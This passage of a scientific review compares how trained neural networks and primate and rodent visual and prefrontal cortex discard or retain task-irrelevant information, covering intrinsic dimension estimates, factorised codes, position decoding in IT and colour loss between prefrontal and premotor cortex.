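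The hybrids show that the pruning of contrast information in single units depends on learned weights. They do not show compression, because the researchers compared only fully trained and random weights and did not estimate I(X;T) for whole layers.

Muratore and colleagues roughly match the rat areas V1, LM, LI and LL to layers 5 to 8 of VGG-16. This would explain why contrast information falls without first rising in the rat recordings, since in the network it stops rising by the third layer. The match is weaker for corners. The share of neurons tuned to two orientations at once, which the researchers treat as a sign of corner detection, grows from V1 to LL, but corner information per unit in VGG-16 has already peaked by layer 5. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the share of tuned neurons and the average information per unit are different measures.

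### Intrinsic dimension

Muratore and colleagues connect the loss of low-level information to a change in intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a set of points without much loss. The response of a layer with 4,096 units to one image is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. But if the images show one object turning about a single axis, the points lie along a curve, and their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the object's angle is enough to locate each point.

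Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated this quantity from the distances between neighbouring points. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest one. If the points are spread evenly over a surface of dimension d, this ratio, μ, has the probability density

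f(μ) = d μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

and the most likely value of d, given N points, is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, about 1.07 in ten and about 1.007 in a hundred, so in high dimensions the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

Ansuini and colleagues applied the method to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven categories. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20–40% of the way through the layers, then fell to around ten at the output. In AlexNet, an older network, it rose less before falling. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on new images (correlation 0.94).

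Both the rise and the fall depended on training, since the estimated dimension stayed nearly flat across an untrained VGG-16. The fall also depended on labels that were predictable from the images. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, it memorised them all, but the dimension grew in the second half of the network.

The researchers also followed one VGG-16 as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Over training, the dimension increased in the early and middle layers and decreased in the last ones. In the last hidden layer, it fell at first and then slowly rose. The information-bottleneck account suggests the fall should come later, but dimension is not the same as information, so this result does not test the account directly.

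Muratore and colleagues applied the same method to the rat recordings, using 38 views of each of the ten objects. V1 had the lowest dimension and LI the highest, with LM and LL in between, and this ranking held regardless of how many neurons they included. Dimension fell much less from LI to LL than it did in the networks. They point out that LL is not the last area in the rat's object pathway, and that the final layers of a classifier may correspond better to brain regions for memory and decisions.

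### The proposed link between dimension and pruning

Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the dimension rises because early layers remove irrelevant properties such as luminance. They tested this with the digits, for which a small network had shown no initial rise. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, uniformly across its pixels, and retrained the network.

The change gave the images another way to differ, but the estimated dimension at the input dropped from about 13 to about 3 because the brightness differences were large enough to dominate the distances between images and hide the variation in the digits' shapes. The retrained network classified about 98% of the altered digits correctly, and the dimension now rose in its early layers before falling. The rise could be explained if those layers remove brightness differences, making the other dimensions detectable again.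 Muratore and colleagues consider the rise in dimension from V1 to LI strong support for this explanation, because luminance and contrast information decrease along the same pathway.

However, the information and dimension curves do not match closely. Contrast information per neuron also falls from LI to LL, where the dimension decreases. In VGG-16, luminance information keeps falling in layers where the dimension is already declining. Luminance information also falls with depth in the random copy of VGG-16, even though the dimension of an untrained VGG-16 stays flat.

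Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase through Lipschitz layers, much as mutual information cannot increase in a chain of processing. A layer is Lipschitz if the difference between two outputs is never more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. Convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and most other common components are Lipschitz. The reported rises must therefore reflect something other than an increase in the true dimension.

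They propose that the estimates reflect how evenly the variation is spread across directions. In convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models, they found that a measure of this spread rose and fell with the estimated dimension. The digit experiment fits their explanation. A layer that only divided the brightness direction by a hundred would raise the estimate without losing any information, because the next layer could undo the division. A rise in estimated dimension can therefore show that brightness accounts for less of the variation in a layer, but not that the layer has lost information about brightness.

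*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same warning about stretched directions. The estimated dimension fell steadily with depth in its convolutional networks, which were trained on artificial data with a built-in hierarchy, so the dimension does not always rise in the early layers.

Ansuini and colleagues also counted how many straight-line directions were needed to cover 90% of the variance in each layer of VGG-16. This count followed a similar curve across the layers in trained and untrained networks, but intrinsic dimension rose and then fell only in the trained network. At least by this count, the spread of variance does not explain the effect of training.

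### Does category information displace image detail?

Muratore and colleagues conclude that low-level information and category information trade off along visual hierarchies. Their curves do run in opposite directions in the later layers, but in a strict trade-off, a layer could gain one only by losing the other. Even the last hidden layer of VGG-16 has ample room for both, since it has 4,096 units and identifying one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits.

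The timing is also evidence against a direct exchange, because single units lose much of their image detail well before their category information begins to rise. Training removes most of the luminance information in the first layer, and contrast information falls sharply after the third, but category information per unit starts increasing only about halfway through the network. The early losses may still contribute to the later gain, but the curves are not enough to show this.

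The average information in single units can also fall while the layer as a whole loses none. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*. They trained 75 convolutional networks, each to reproduce one person's choices and response times in a computer game where players had to report which way a central bird was pointing and ignore the birds around it. They measured normalised information in single units, as Muratore and colleagues had, and also trained linear classifiers on each layer.

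Information per unit about the central bird's direction peaked at the fourth convolutional layer and fell over the next two. Yet a linear classifier could identify the direction almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, with at least 97% accuracy at that layer. The networks had kept this information, which the task required, but had moved from units that each preferred one direction to a code spread over many units. For the surrounding birds, too, information per unit fell more than classifier accuracy did.

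This effect was weaker in networks that Jaffe and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, on the correct answers instead of the person's answers. Single units in the same two layers of those networks kept more direction information. VGG-16 also learned from correct labels, so its information may be less spread out across units.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) provides better evidence of losses in whole layers. Hermann and Lampinen created images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these properties. They then used linear classifiers to decode all three from the upper layers. The property a network was trained to classify was easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless accuracy was already at its maximum. The other two were harder to decode than in an untrained network, but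 accuracy stayed above chance.

Another experiment came closer to showing that one property can displace another. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to decode from two of its layers than from the same layers of an untrained network. Training had suppressed shape, even though it was useful for the task, because colour was easier to use. But the shape information might have survived in a form that a linear decoder could not read.

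Properties such as pose and position also largely remain. *Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs* (2015) reports that in the late layers of a trained network, an object's category became easier to decode and its pose became harder, but pose estimates were still about 63% accurate. In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021), an object's location, size and orientation became easier to decode over successive time steps. The networks had learned only to sort objects into 20 categories, which they did with 81% accuracy.

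### Transformers and self-supervised networks

Muratore and colleagues studied only VGG networks, partly because their method requires a well-defined receptive field for each unit. Shortcut connections make receptive fields harder to define in ResNets. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, pose a similar problem because attention can combine information from all the patches as early as the first layer. Later studies of these networks have mostly used other measures, so they test the general pattern without repeating the estimates in bits.

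In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four vision transformers. One was trained with category labels, one with captions and two with self-supervision, which uses no labels. For each unit, they found the images that activated it most and chose the word that best described them. Units with colour words were the largest group in the first layer and almost disappeared by the last. Words for textures were most common in early and middle layers, and words for objects, animals and plants in late ones. The order was similar in ResNet-50.

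This result helps address a weakness of the VGG-16 experiment, where receptive fields grow with depth. The same progression appeared in transformers, which have no such constraint, and in networks that had never received category labels. However, the measure is coarse because each unit gets only one word, so a unit with an animal word may still carry information about colour. The researchers also kept only the roughly 320 of 768 units in each layer with the most reliable descriptions, and they did not include networks with random weights.

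When Dorszewski and colleagues further trained three of the transformers to classify blood cells, a task in which colour and shape matter most, the share of units with colour and texture words grew and the share with object words shrank. The decline of colour units with depth therefore depends partly on what the network has to classify.

Estimated dimension also rises and then falls across the layers of transformers. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) reports this pattern for attention heads, the components that combine information from different patches, in networks trained with or without labels. A single direction accounted for about 50% of the variance in early layers and about 10% in later ones, which is consistent with a few properties dominating the early layers. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) found a similar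 curve in a small self-supervised image transformer, but its peak was only about 25, well below the values in convolutional classifiers.

Self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels, also differ in which image detail they represent. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (2023) compared contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, with masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches. Contrastive learning favoured low-frequency information, such as overall shape, while masked image modelling favoured high-frequency information, such as fine texture.

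## Position, size and shape in monkey and human visual cortex

Image classifiers trained only to name categories still keep some information about an object's pose and position in their late layers. The evidence against a simple trade-off between such detail and category information is stronger in primates, where an object's position and size can become easier to read out along the ventral stream, together with its category.

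An older account of the ventral stream predicts instead that neurons become less sensitive to position as they become more tolerant of changes in it. Receptive fields grow from V1 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). This is usually explained by pooling, in which a neuron combines the outputs of several neurons that prefer the same feature at slightly different places, so it responds to the feature at any of them. Over several stages, pooling makes neurons tolerate changes in position, but each stage mixes up the places it combines. Yamins (2025), in *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream*, describes this prediction and its consequence, that the brain must get position and size from earlier areas or from the dorsal stream, a separate visual pathway.

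James DiCarlo and David Cox proposed a geometric account in 2007 in which the ventral stream untangles the surfaces that belong to different objects. The stream can do this without shrinking each surface to a point, so different views of an object can still produce different responses. The account leaves open how much position information survives in IT.

### Reading position and size from IT

Ha Hong, Daniel Yamins, Najib Majaj and James DiCarlo tested the supposed trade-off in 2016. They created 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each image showed one object at a random position, size and pose in front of a photograph of a real scene. They chose the scenes at random so that the background would give no clue to the category. They then recorded from V4 and IT while macaques viewed the images.

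The researchers trained a linear decoder for each property. Some decoders identified the category or the particular object, and others estimated category-orthogonal properties, including horizontal and vertical position, width, height, perimeter, aspect ratio, the angle of the object's longest axis and its rotation in three dimensions. For comparison, the researchers trained the same decoders on the raw pixels and on the output of a model of V1.

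IT gave the best read-out of every property, including position. V4 did better than the V1-like model on most of them. A simple trade-off between category and position information would have made IT best for category and worst for position. The V1 results come from a model, not recordings, but the advantage of IT over V4 does not depend on that model.

Hong and colleagues also estimated how many recording sites a decoder would need to match human performance. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites, so they extrapolated beyond the sites they had recorded. With responses averaged over repeated presentations, the decoder would need about 700 IT sites on average across the properties. For most properties, it would need thousands to millions of V4 sites. They recorded from only 126 V4 sites, so the larger estimates are rough.

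The ranking reversed for simpler images. When the researchers showed a patch of striped grating on a plain grey background, position and orientation could be read out better from the V1-like model than from V4 or IT. Yamins concludes that properties such as position are not really low-level when the object is complex and the background is cluttered. He also suggests that IT infers the scene that produced the image, including what the object is, where it is and how large it is.

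### How position can become easier to read

These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, because the rise is in usable information. On a grey background, the location of the activity in V1 directly shows where the grating is. In a cluttered scene, the object and the background both produce edges, so a decoder has to work out which edges belong to the object before it can locate the object. Suppose there are two places, left and right, with two edge-detecting units at each. At the object's location, the two units are either both on or both off. At the other location, exactly one is on. If all the allowed patterns are equally likely, each unit is on half the time wherever the object is, and a linear classifier that outputs probabilities extracts 0 bits about position. A second layer has one unit for each place, which switches on when the two units there agree. A linear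 classifier can read the full bit about position from this layer, although the first layer already contained it.

Hong and colleagues found a similar improvement in a six-layer convolutional network they had trained only to categorise photographs. On the images from the monkey experiment, the read-out of position, size and rotation improved from layer to layer. It also improved during training, along with categorisation, even though the goal of training was to make the network's answers independent of position. A likely reason is that separating an object from its background helps both to name and to locate it.

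The rise during training conflicts with a simple version of the idea that networks discard whatever their labels do not require. But it does not rule out compression, because the researchers measured linear read-out, not I(X;T). A layer could lose much of its information about the background while the object's position became easier to read out linearly.

Large receptive fields also need not prevent a visual area from encoding position accurately. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* (2017) reports that activity in high-level areas of the human brain predicted an object's position, especially its horizontal position, about as accurately as activity in low-level areas did. The paper draws on a theoretical result about Fisher information, which limits how precisely any decoder can estimate a quantity such as position. If receptive fields cover the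 visual field evenly, widening them need not lower the Fisher information of the whole population.

If every receptive field doubles in width but the number of neurons stays the same, each neuron's response changes half as steeply with position. Its Fisher information about position depends on the square of that slope, so it falls to a quarter. But each field now covers four times the area, so four times as many neurons respond to an object at any given place. If the neurons' noise is independent, the two effects cancel, and the population's total Fisher information stays the same.

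### Separate directions for separate properties

A population of neurons can represent several properties at once if each property changes the population's activity in a different direction. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, call this factorisation and contrast it with invariance, in which a property barely changes the activity.

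Suppose two neurons respond to a cube or a ball, which can appear on the left or the right. The table gives each neuron's firing rate, relative to its average, under three possible codes. A property counts as readable if a threshold on some weighted sum of the two rates always identifies it correctly.

| Code | Cube, left | Cube, right | Ball, left | Ball, right | Object readable? | Position readable? |
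|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | (1, 2) | Yes | Yes |
| Entangled | (−3, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (3, 0) | No | Yes |
| Invariant | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes | No |

In the factorised code, the object changes only neuron 1 and position changes only neuron 2. In the entangled code, object and position both change neuron 1. The objects alternate cube, ball, cube, ball as neuron 1's firing rate increases, so no threshold on that rate can separate cubes from balls. The entangled code has still lost no information, because all four responses differ, whereas the invariant code has lost position altogether.

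Factorisation doesn't require separate neurons for each property. If we rotated the factorised code by 45 degrees, both neurons would respond to both properties, but the directions encoding the properties would still be at right angles and a linear decoder could still read both.

Lindsey and Issa define a score for each strategy. For position, let a be the variance it causes along the directions in which other properties change the activity, b the variance it causes along its own separate directions, and c the variance that the other properties cause. Then

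factorisation = 1 − a / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (a + b) / (a + b + c)

In the example, the object causes a variance of 1. Position causes a variance of 4 in both the factorised and the entangled code, so both have an invariance of 1 − 4/5, or 0.2, but their factorisation scores are 1 and 0 respectively. Two codes can therefore be equally sensitive to position but differ in whether position interferes with reading out the object.

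Lindsey and Issa applied these scores to existing recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT. Invariance rose from V4 to IT, so the older account was right that tolerance increases, but factorisation rose too. The recordings came from DiCarlo's laboratory and also used 64 objects, so they are not fully independent evidence for the result of Hong and colleagues.

To test how much factorisation matters, Lindsey and Issa rotated the average responses to the objects in the recorded data, so that the differences between objects lay along the same directions as the differences between views of one object. This left the invariance scores and mean firing rates unchanged, but it made a linear decoder much worse at identifying the objects in both areas. Invariance alone therefore cannot explain how well a linear decoder can identify the objects. The test does not show that other brain areas read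 IT as a linear decoder does.

They also measured a wide range of artificial networks, using 4,000 images that varied one property of a scene at a time. They tested four properties that do not define an object: background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. In the final layers, training increased the factorisation of all four. Compared with an untrained network, invariance typically rose for background and lighting but fell for pose and viewpoint.

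The networks with more factorisation also tended to better predict brain activity and behaviour across 12 data sets from monkeys and humans. Greater invariance to background and lighting was associated with better predictions too, but greater invariance to pose or viewpoint was not. These correlations across networks are only indirect evidence about how the brain represents lighting or viewpoint.

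Srinath, Ni and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli*. They showed two monkeys 125 computer-generated images of a banana in front of leaves and branches, combining five positions for the banana, five rotations for the background objects and five depths. They recorded from about 90 sites in V4 at a time.

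A single linear decoder could estimate the banana's position across all 25 backgrounds about as well as separate decoders fitted to each background. In an example session, its estimates correlated with the true positions at 0.73. When the researchers tested a decoder from one background on another, accuracy fell slightly as the backgrounds became more different, so the directions for position and background were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Much of the separation between properties is therefore already present in V4, before IT. In a separate experiment, changes in the background had little effect on how precisely people judged the banana's position.

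### When shape fades and category grows

Other experiments do find opposite trends. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues scanned people's brains while they viewed images of objects whose shape did not predict their category. Set A had 32 images of animals and other objects, half of them elongated and half rounded. Set B had 54 images covering six categories and nine shapes.

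For every pair of images, the researchers measured how much the activity patterns differed. They compared these differences with people's judgements of how much the objects differed in shape or category. The table shows the agreement in V1 and in the anterior part of ventral temporal cortex, roughly the human counterpart of IT.

| Images | Property | V1 | Anterior ventral temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
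| Set A | Shape | 18% | 10% |
| Set A | Category | −6% | 40% |
| Set B | Shape | 18% | 4% |
| Set B | Category | 1% | 6% |

These percentages come from correlations, so they can be negative and are not shares of the information in an area. In both sets, agreement with shape fell and agreement with category rose, but the size of the change depended heavily on the images. Zeman and colleagues suggest that shape was better preserved in Set A because elongation is a fairly abstract property, whereas the shapes in Set B depended more on an object's outline on the retina. Category agreement may have been higher in Set A because it had only two broad categories.

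They found a less consistent pattern in four networks trained on ImageNet. Category agreement stayed low through most layers and peaked at the last one, while shape agreement generally fell only near the end. The trends for shape and category differed significantly in three of the eight combinations of network and image set. In CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, the last layer still agreed more with shape than with category for both image sets.

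Single-neuron recordings in monkeys suggest that simple properties still matter a great deal in IT. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations*, Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) recorded from 94 neurons in anterior IT while two macaques viewed 213 greyscale pictures. Zoccolan, of the rat laboratory, and DiCarlo were co-authors.

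Baldassi and colleagues grouped the pictures by how similar the neural responses to them were. The two largest groups differed in object area, meaning how much of the picture an object filled. More than 60% of the objects in one group were above the median area, compared with about 20% in the other. Animals made up about 40% of each group, so the two groups did not separate animals from inanimate objects.

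Area also correlated at −0.69 with the main direction of variation in the responses, and luminance correlated at −0.46 with the third direction. The signs are arbitrary because a direction can point either way. Area was the clearest single trend, but the first two directions together explained only about 15% of the variance. Some categories, such as birds and four-limbed animals, still formed groups that visual similarity could not explain.

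### Why the findings differ

Decoding accuracy and similarity between patterns measure different things. Suppose a change of shape moves the activity by one unit in both an early and a late area, always in a direction that category does not affect. A change of category leaves the activity in the early area unchanged but moves it by three units in the late one. With equal noise, a linear decoder can read shape equally well in both areas. But in the late area, most of the difference between patterns comes from category, so the similarity between patterns matches judgements of shape less closely. The fall that Zeman and colleagues found could therefore reflect a loss of shape information, larger category differences, or both.

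The choice of images matters as much. IT is better than V4 at locating a plane in front of a cluttered scene, but V1 does better with striped patches on grey. Karami and colleagues also used plain stripes in their macaque scans, so their somewhat lower accuracy in IT than in V1 is unsurprising and does not predict the result for complex objects. The set of objects can also determine whether category stands out. Zeman and colleagues deliberately balanced their animals and other objects for shape, while Baldassi and colleagues used a much more varied set and recorded from a small part of IT. Differences between human and monkey brains could also contribute.

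Lighting can change without any change in the object, and networks tend to become less sensitive to it with training. Position, size and pose, however, matter for reaching and moving as well as for recognition. The decline of luminance information in rats therefore gives little reason to expect position information to decline in the same way in primates. Results vary even among properties that the labels ignore. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, training made these properties harder to decode.

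A trade-off can also exist within small parts of an area but not across the area as a whole. Karami and colleagues divided IT into the small volumes that a scanner can resolve. Volumes that responded to faces, bodies and objects alike carried more orientation information than those that responded to only one of these. Units near the output of image-classifying networks showed the same difference. Someone who looked only at the most category-selective parts of IT would therefore underestimate how much orientation information the area holds.

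### Position and size after object training

*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) also compared trained and untrained macaques on properties that the training had not rewarded. Three monkeys had learned to identify eight objects shown at random positions, sizes and angles on varied backgrounds, and three had not. All six simply looked at the images during the recordings, which removed any effect of performing the task at the time.

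Linear decoders estimated an object's horizontal and vertical position about 21% better in the trained monkeys, and its size about 50% better. Estimates of rotation did not differ significantly. Each group had three animals, so some of the difference could reflect variation between individuals, and the decoders again measured usable information. But there was no sign that learning to identify objects made position or size harder to read from IT.

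The researchers then trained artificial networks on the same images and objects. Of the 208 networks that performed as well as the monkeys, 59 also matched the changes in IT on three measures of object information. Those 59 best predicted the gains for position and size, although they too had been trained only to identify the object.

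## Task-irrelevant features in the brain during a decision

An animal trained only to identify objects may still need to know where they are, so position information in its visual cortex isn't necessarily useless to it. Decision tasks allow a stricter test of what the brain does with irrelevant information, because an experimenter can make a feature irrelevant to the response, or relevant at one stage of the decision but not the next.

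*A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* (Kleinman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which colour matters only at first. Monkeys saw a checkerboard of 225 red and green squares, with a red target on one side and a green target on the other. They received juice for touching the target that matched the board's more common colour. The targets swapped sides at random between trials.

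| More common colour | Red target | Correct reach |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | Left |
| Red | Right | Right |
| Green | Left | Right |
| Green | Right | Left |

A reach to the left is equally likely to follow a red board or a green one, so once the monkey has chosen a side, the movement no longer depends on colour. Ignoring how difficult each board is, the colour and the target arrangement together carry 2 bits of information, and the correct side carries 1. The ideal representation for controlling the movement under the information bottleneck keeps that 1 bit and carries no information about colour alone or arrangement alone.

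### Colour in prefrontal and premotor cortex

Kleinman and colleagues recorded 2,819 units in one monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps combine information for decisions. They also analysed 996 units from the dorsal premotor cortex of that monkey and a second one. Premotor cortex helps prepare movements and lies further along the path from seeing to acting.

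In each session, they trained a decoder on 2 to 49 simultaneously recorded units, using activity from 300 milliseconds before the movement began to 100 milliseconds after. They estimated usable information as 1 bit minus the decoder's average penalty. The figures in the table come from the revised version of the paper, *The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making* (2025). Chance accuracy is 50%.

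| What the decoder identified | Prefrontal accuracy | Premotor accuracy | Prefrontal bits | Premotor bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the reach | 86% | 88% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Arrangement of the targets | 59% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| Colour chosen | 57% | 51% | 0.06 | 0.005 |

Direction was at least as easy to decode from premotor cortex as from prefrontal cortex, so the premotor recordings were not simply poorer. But prefrontal cortex held only a small amount of colour information, and premotor cortex held almost none. The averages in bits include only sessions in which decoding was reliably better than chance, which for colour were about half of the prefrontal sessions and a fifth of the premotor ones. A typical session therefore held less colour information than the table suggests. All of the prefrontal data came from one animal.

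### Where a model network loses colour

To study how colour information might disappear between areas, Kleinman and colleagues trained a recurrent network, in which units send signals back to one another over time. It had three areas of 100 units each, and only the first received the inputs, which were the colours of the two targets and a noisy signal of the balance between red and green. The network had to signal a left or right reach, and its loss function did not explicitly penalise colour information.

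After training, a decoder could identify colour with 93% accuracy from the first area and 51% from the third. Its accuracy for direction rose from 94% to 99%. The decoder was a small nonlinear network, so the drop for colour was not just a change to a form that a linear decoder would miss. Most of the loss happened between the first and second areas. The main colour pattern accounted for 5.6% of the variance in the first area, while colour accounted for only 0.14% in the second.

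The researchers considered whether connections within the first area dampened colour activity over time, or whether the connections to the second area failed to pass it on. They found that connections within the first area amplified this activity, so the loss came from the connections between areas.

These connections form a matrix of weights that transmits some patterns of activity much more strongly than others. The pattern that encoded direction lined up closely with the one the matrix transmitted most strongly, while the pattern that encoded colour lined up no better than a random pattern would. Training had therefore favoured the transmission of direction without specifically blocking colour.

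A signal that aligns with the matrix only by chance arrives much weaker. The matrix took input from 80 excitatory units, and a random pattern in 80 dimensions has on average only 1/80 of its squared length along any one direction. If the matrix transmitted only one pattern, a random pattern would arrive with about 1% of the power of a perfectly aligned one. The actual matrix also transmitted other patterns weakly, and it was invertible, so by itself it lost no information. Colour probably became unreadable because every unit also had random noise, which can mask a weak signal.

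This mechanism works only if the first area represents direction and colour with different patterns of activity. In the network, the two patterns were close to perpendicular, with an overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap in the monkey's prefrontal cortex was 0.18, so the same mechanism is possible there, but the researchers could not measure the connections between the monkey's brain areas.

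Kleinman and colleagues tried variations of their networks which show that depth alone does not force later areas to lose stimulus information. One reviewer of the revised paper had objected that any model area that receives the stimulus will trivially represent it, and that later areas will naturally lose some of that information. Three-area networks kept considerable colour information in their last area when each unit could excite some units and inhibit others, even with only 1% of the possible forward connections between areas. Colour information disappeared when each unit could only excite or only inhibit, as is typical of real neurons, and few forward connections reached inhibitory units. Networks with one or two areas also kept colour information.

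A single-area network could still solve the task, so networks did not need to discard colour to perform well. Kleinman and colleagues tested whether discarding colour had another benefit by adding random errors to the weights that produce the network's output. Networks without colour information tolerated the errors better than those with it, but the two groups also differed in how their units were connected. Among networks with the same design, the researchers found no clear relationship between colour information and tolerance to errors.

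### Irrelevant features in human visual cortex

In people, some irrelevant features seem to fade much earlier, before they leave the visual areas at the back of the brain. *Dynamic Construction of Reduced Representations in the Brain for Perceptual Decision Behavior* (Zhan, Ince and colleagues, 2019) used part of a Salvador Dalí painting that people can see either as two nuns or as a bust of Voltaire. On each trial, each of five observers saw the picture through 60 small, randomly placed openings, some revealing fine detail and others only coarse shading. They answered "the nuns", "Voltaire" or "don't know".

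Each observer completed about 3,400 usable trials, enough for the researchers to work out which parts of the picture influenced the answers. Fine detail in the nuns' faces led people to see nuns, and the coarse outline of a large face led them to see Voltaire. Other parts, such as the areas on either side of Voltaire's face, had little effect.

The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. They calculated the mutual information between how visible a feature was and the activity at thousands of places in the brain, every 2 milliseconds. At first, both relevant and irrelevant features affected activity in the occipital cortex, at the back of the head. Around 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the signals for irrelevant features died out there. Signals for relevant features continued into the temporal lobe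 and, between about 161 and 201 milliseconds, came together in the right fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising faces and objects.

The same pattern appeared in all five observers. However, they all did a single task, so the same features were always irrelevant, and these differed from the relevant ones in position and content. The irrelevant features might have faded because of those differences and not because of the task.

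Changing the task while keeping the images the same removes this problem. Duan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Pre-frontal cortex guides dimension-reducing transformations in the occipito-ventral pathway* and found a similar sequence. Occipital cortex represented both relevant and irrelevant features for the first 120 milliseconds, and only the relevant ones advanced to the temporal lobe. Because the same feature could be relevant in one task and irrelevant in another, fixed differences between features cannot explain the result. Duan and colleagues attribute this selection to guidance from the prefrontal cortex.

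In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored*, Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they sorted photographs either into animals and non-animals or into birds and non-birds. From about 250 milliseconds onward, the researchers could distinguish the responses to birds from those to other animals, but only when the task was to spot birds.

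But the bird task also made it unnecessary to distinguish other animals from vehicles, because the correct answer to both was "no". Brain responses to those two groups were still as easy to tell apart as in the animal task. Poncet and colleagues conclude that the brain adjusts its representations to the task only when the required distinction is difficult. This fits better with the idea that the brain adds detail when needed than with the idea that it removes whatever it doesn't need.

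### Irrelevant evidence that reaches prefrontal cortex

Recordings from monkeys provide a clearer counterexample. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge either the colour or the direction of motion of a cloud of coloured, moving dots. A cue told them which property to judge, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The irrelevant property could point to the wrong answer, but the monkeys mostly ignored it.

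Mante and colleagues analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 clusters in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to direct eye movements. Signals about both colour and motion reached this region whichever one the monkey had to judge, so they found no evidence that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. The evidence for colour is weaker in one of the two monkeys, because its activity patterns for colour and for choice overlapped too much to separate.

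To explain how the monkeys could ignore evidence that had travelled so far into the brain, the researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task. In the network, the accumulated evidence corresponds to a position along a line in the space of possible activity patterns. New input pushes the activity off the line, and the connections between units bring it back. The cue determines which inputs have a lasting effect. When the network has to judge motion, activity pushed off the line by motion input returns to a new place, closer to one of the two answers, while activity pushed off by colour input returns to where it started. Colour information is therefore present for a while but does not change the decision.

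Other work supports the finding that irrelevant evidence reaches prefrontal cortex. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information there using a different method of analysis. For *The lateral prefrontal cortex of primates encodes stimulus colors* (2020), Schwedhelm, Baldauf and Treue recorded electrical signals from a neighbouring area while two macaques matched patterns by colour, motion or both. They could decode colour from about 84 to 112 milliseconds after a pattern appeared, and equally well whether or not it mattered to the task. They mostly could not decode motion, even when the monkeys needed it, so the information in this area did not closely follow what the task required.

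Some weaker filtering before prefrontal cortex remains possible. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two models to prefrontal activity during such decisions. The cue changed how prefrontal neurons affected each other in one model and slightly changed the inputs they received in the other. Both models fitted the data equally well.

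The results from people and monkeys may differ because the features were arranged differently. In Dalí's painting, relevant and irrelevant features lay largely in different places, so attention to certain places could have suppressed the irrelevant ones. Each of Mante's dots had both a colour and a direction, so attention to certain places could not have suppressed one without the other. The checkerboard results fit those of Mante and colleagues, since colour reached prefrontal cortex in both experiments and faded only on the way to premotor cortex.

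### Optimal compression or selective routing

Selective routing could be a simpler explanation than the information bottleneck for the loss of colour information between prefrontal and premotor cortex. In selective routing, an area sends some of its signals to one destination and keeps the rest or sends them elsewhere. This mechanism could result in optimal compression, so both accounts could be true, but evidence of routing alone does not show that the compression is optimal.

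An earlier experiment suggests that premotor cortex receives little colour information in the first place. Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019), in *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity*, used a similar task but sometimes showed the checkerboard before the targets. On those trials, one of their two monkeys had at least a second to judge the colour before it could plan a reach. It seems to have used this time, since with the hardest boards it started its reach about 342 milliseconds after the targets appeared. When the targets came first, it started about 529 milliseconds after the board appeared. Half of the 104 premotor units recorded in this monkey responded when the board appeared, but virtually no unit in either monkey distinguished between the colours.

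The monkey had to remember the colour during that wait, so some other part of its brain must have held it. The bottleneck formula can't be used to identify which part. Before the targets appeared, colour alone carried 0 bits about the side of the coming reach. If an area's response to the board alone were compressed according to the formula, with the side of the reach as Y, the colour would be lost and the task would be impossible.

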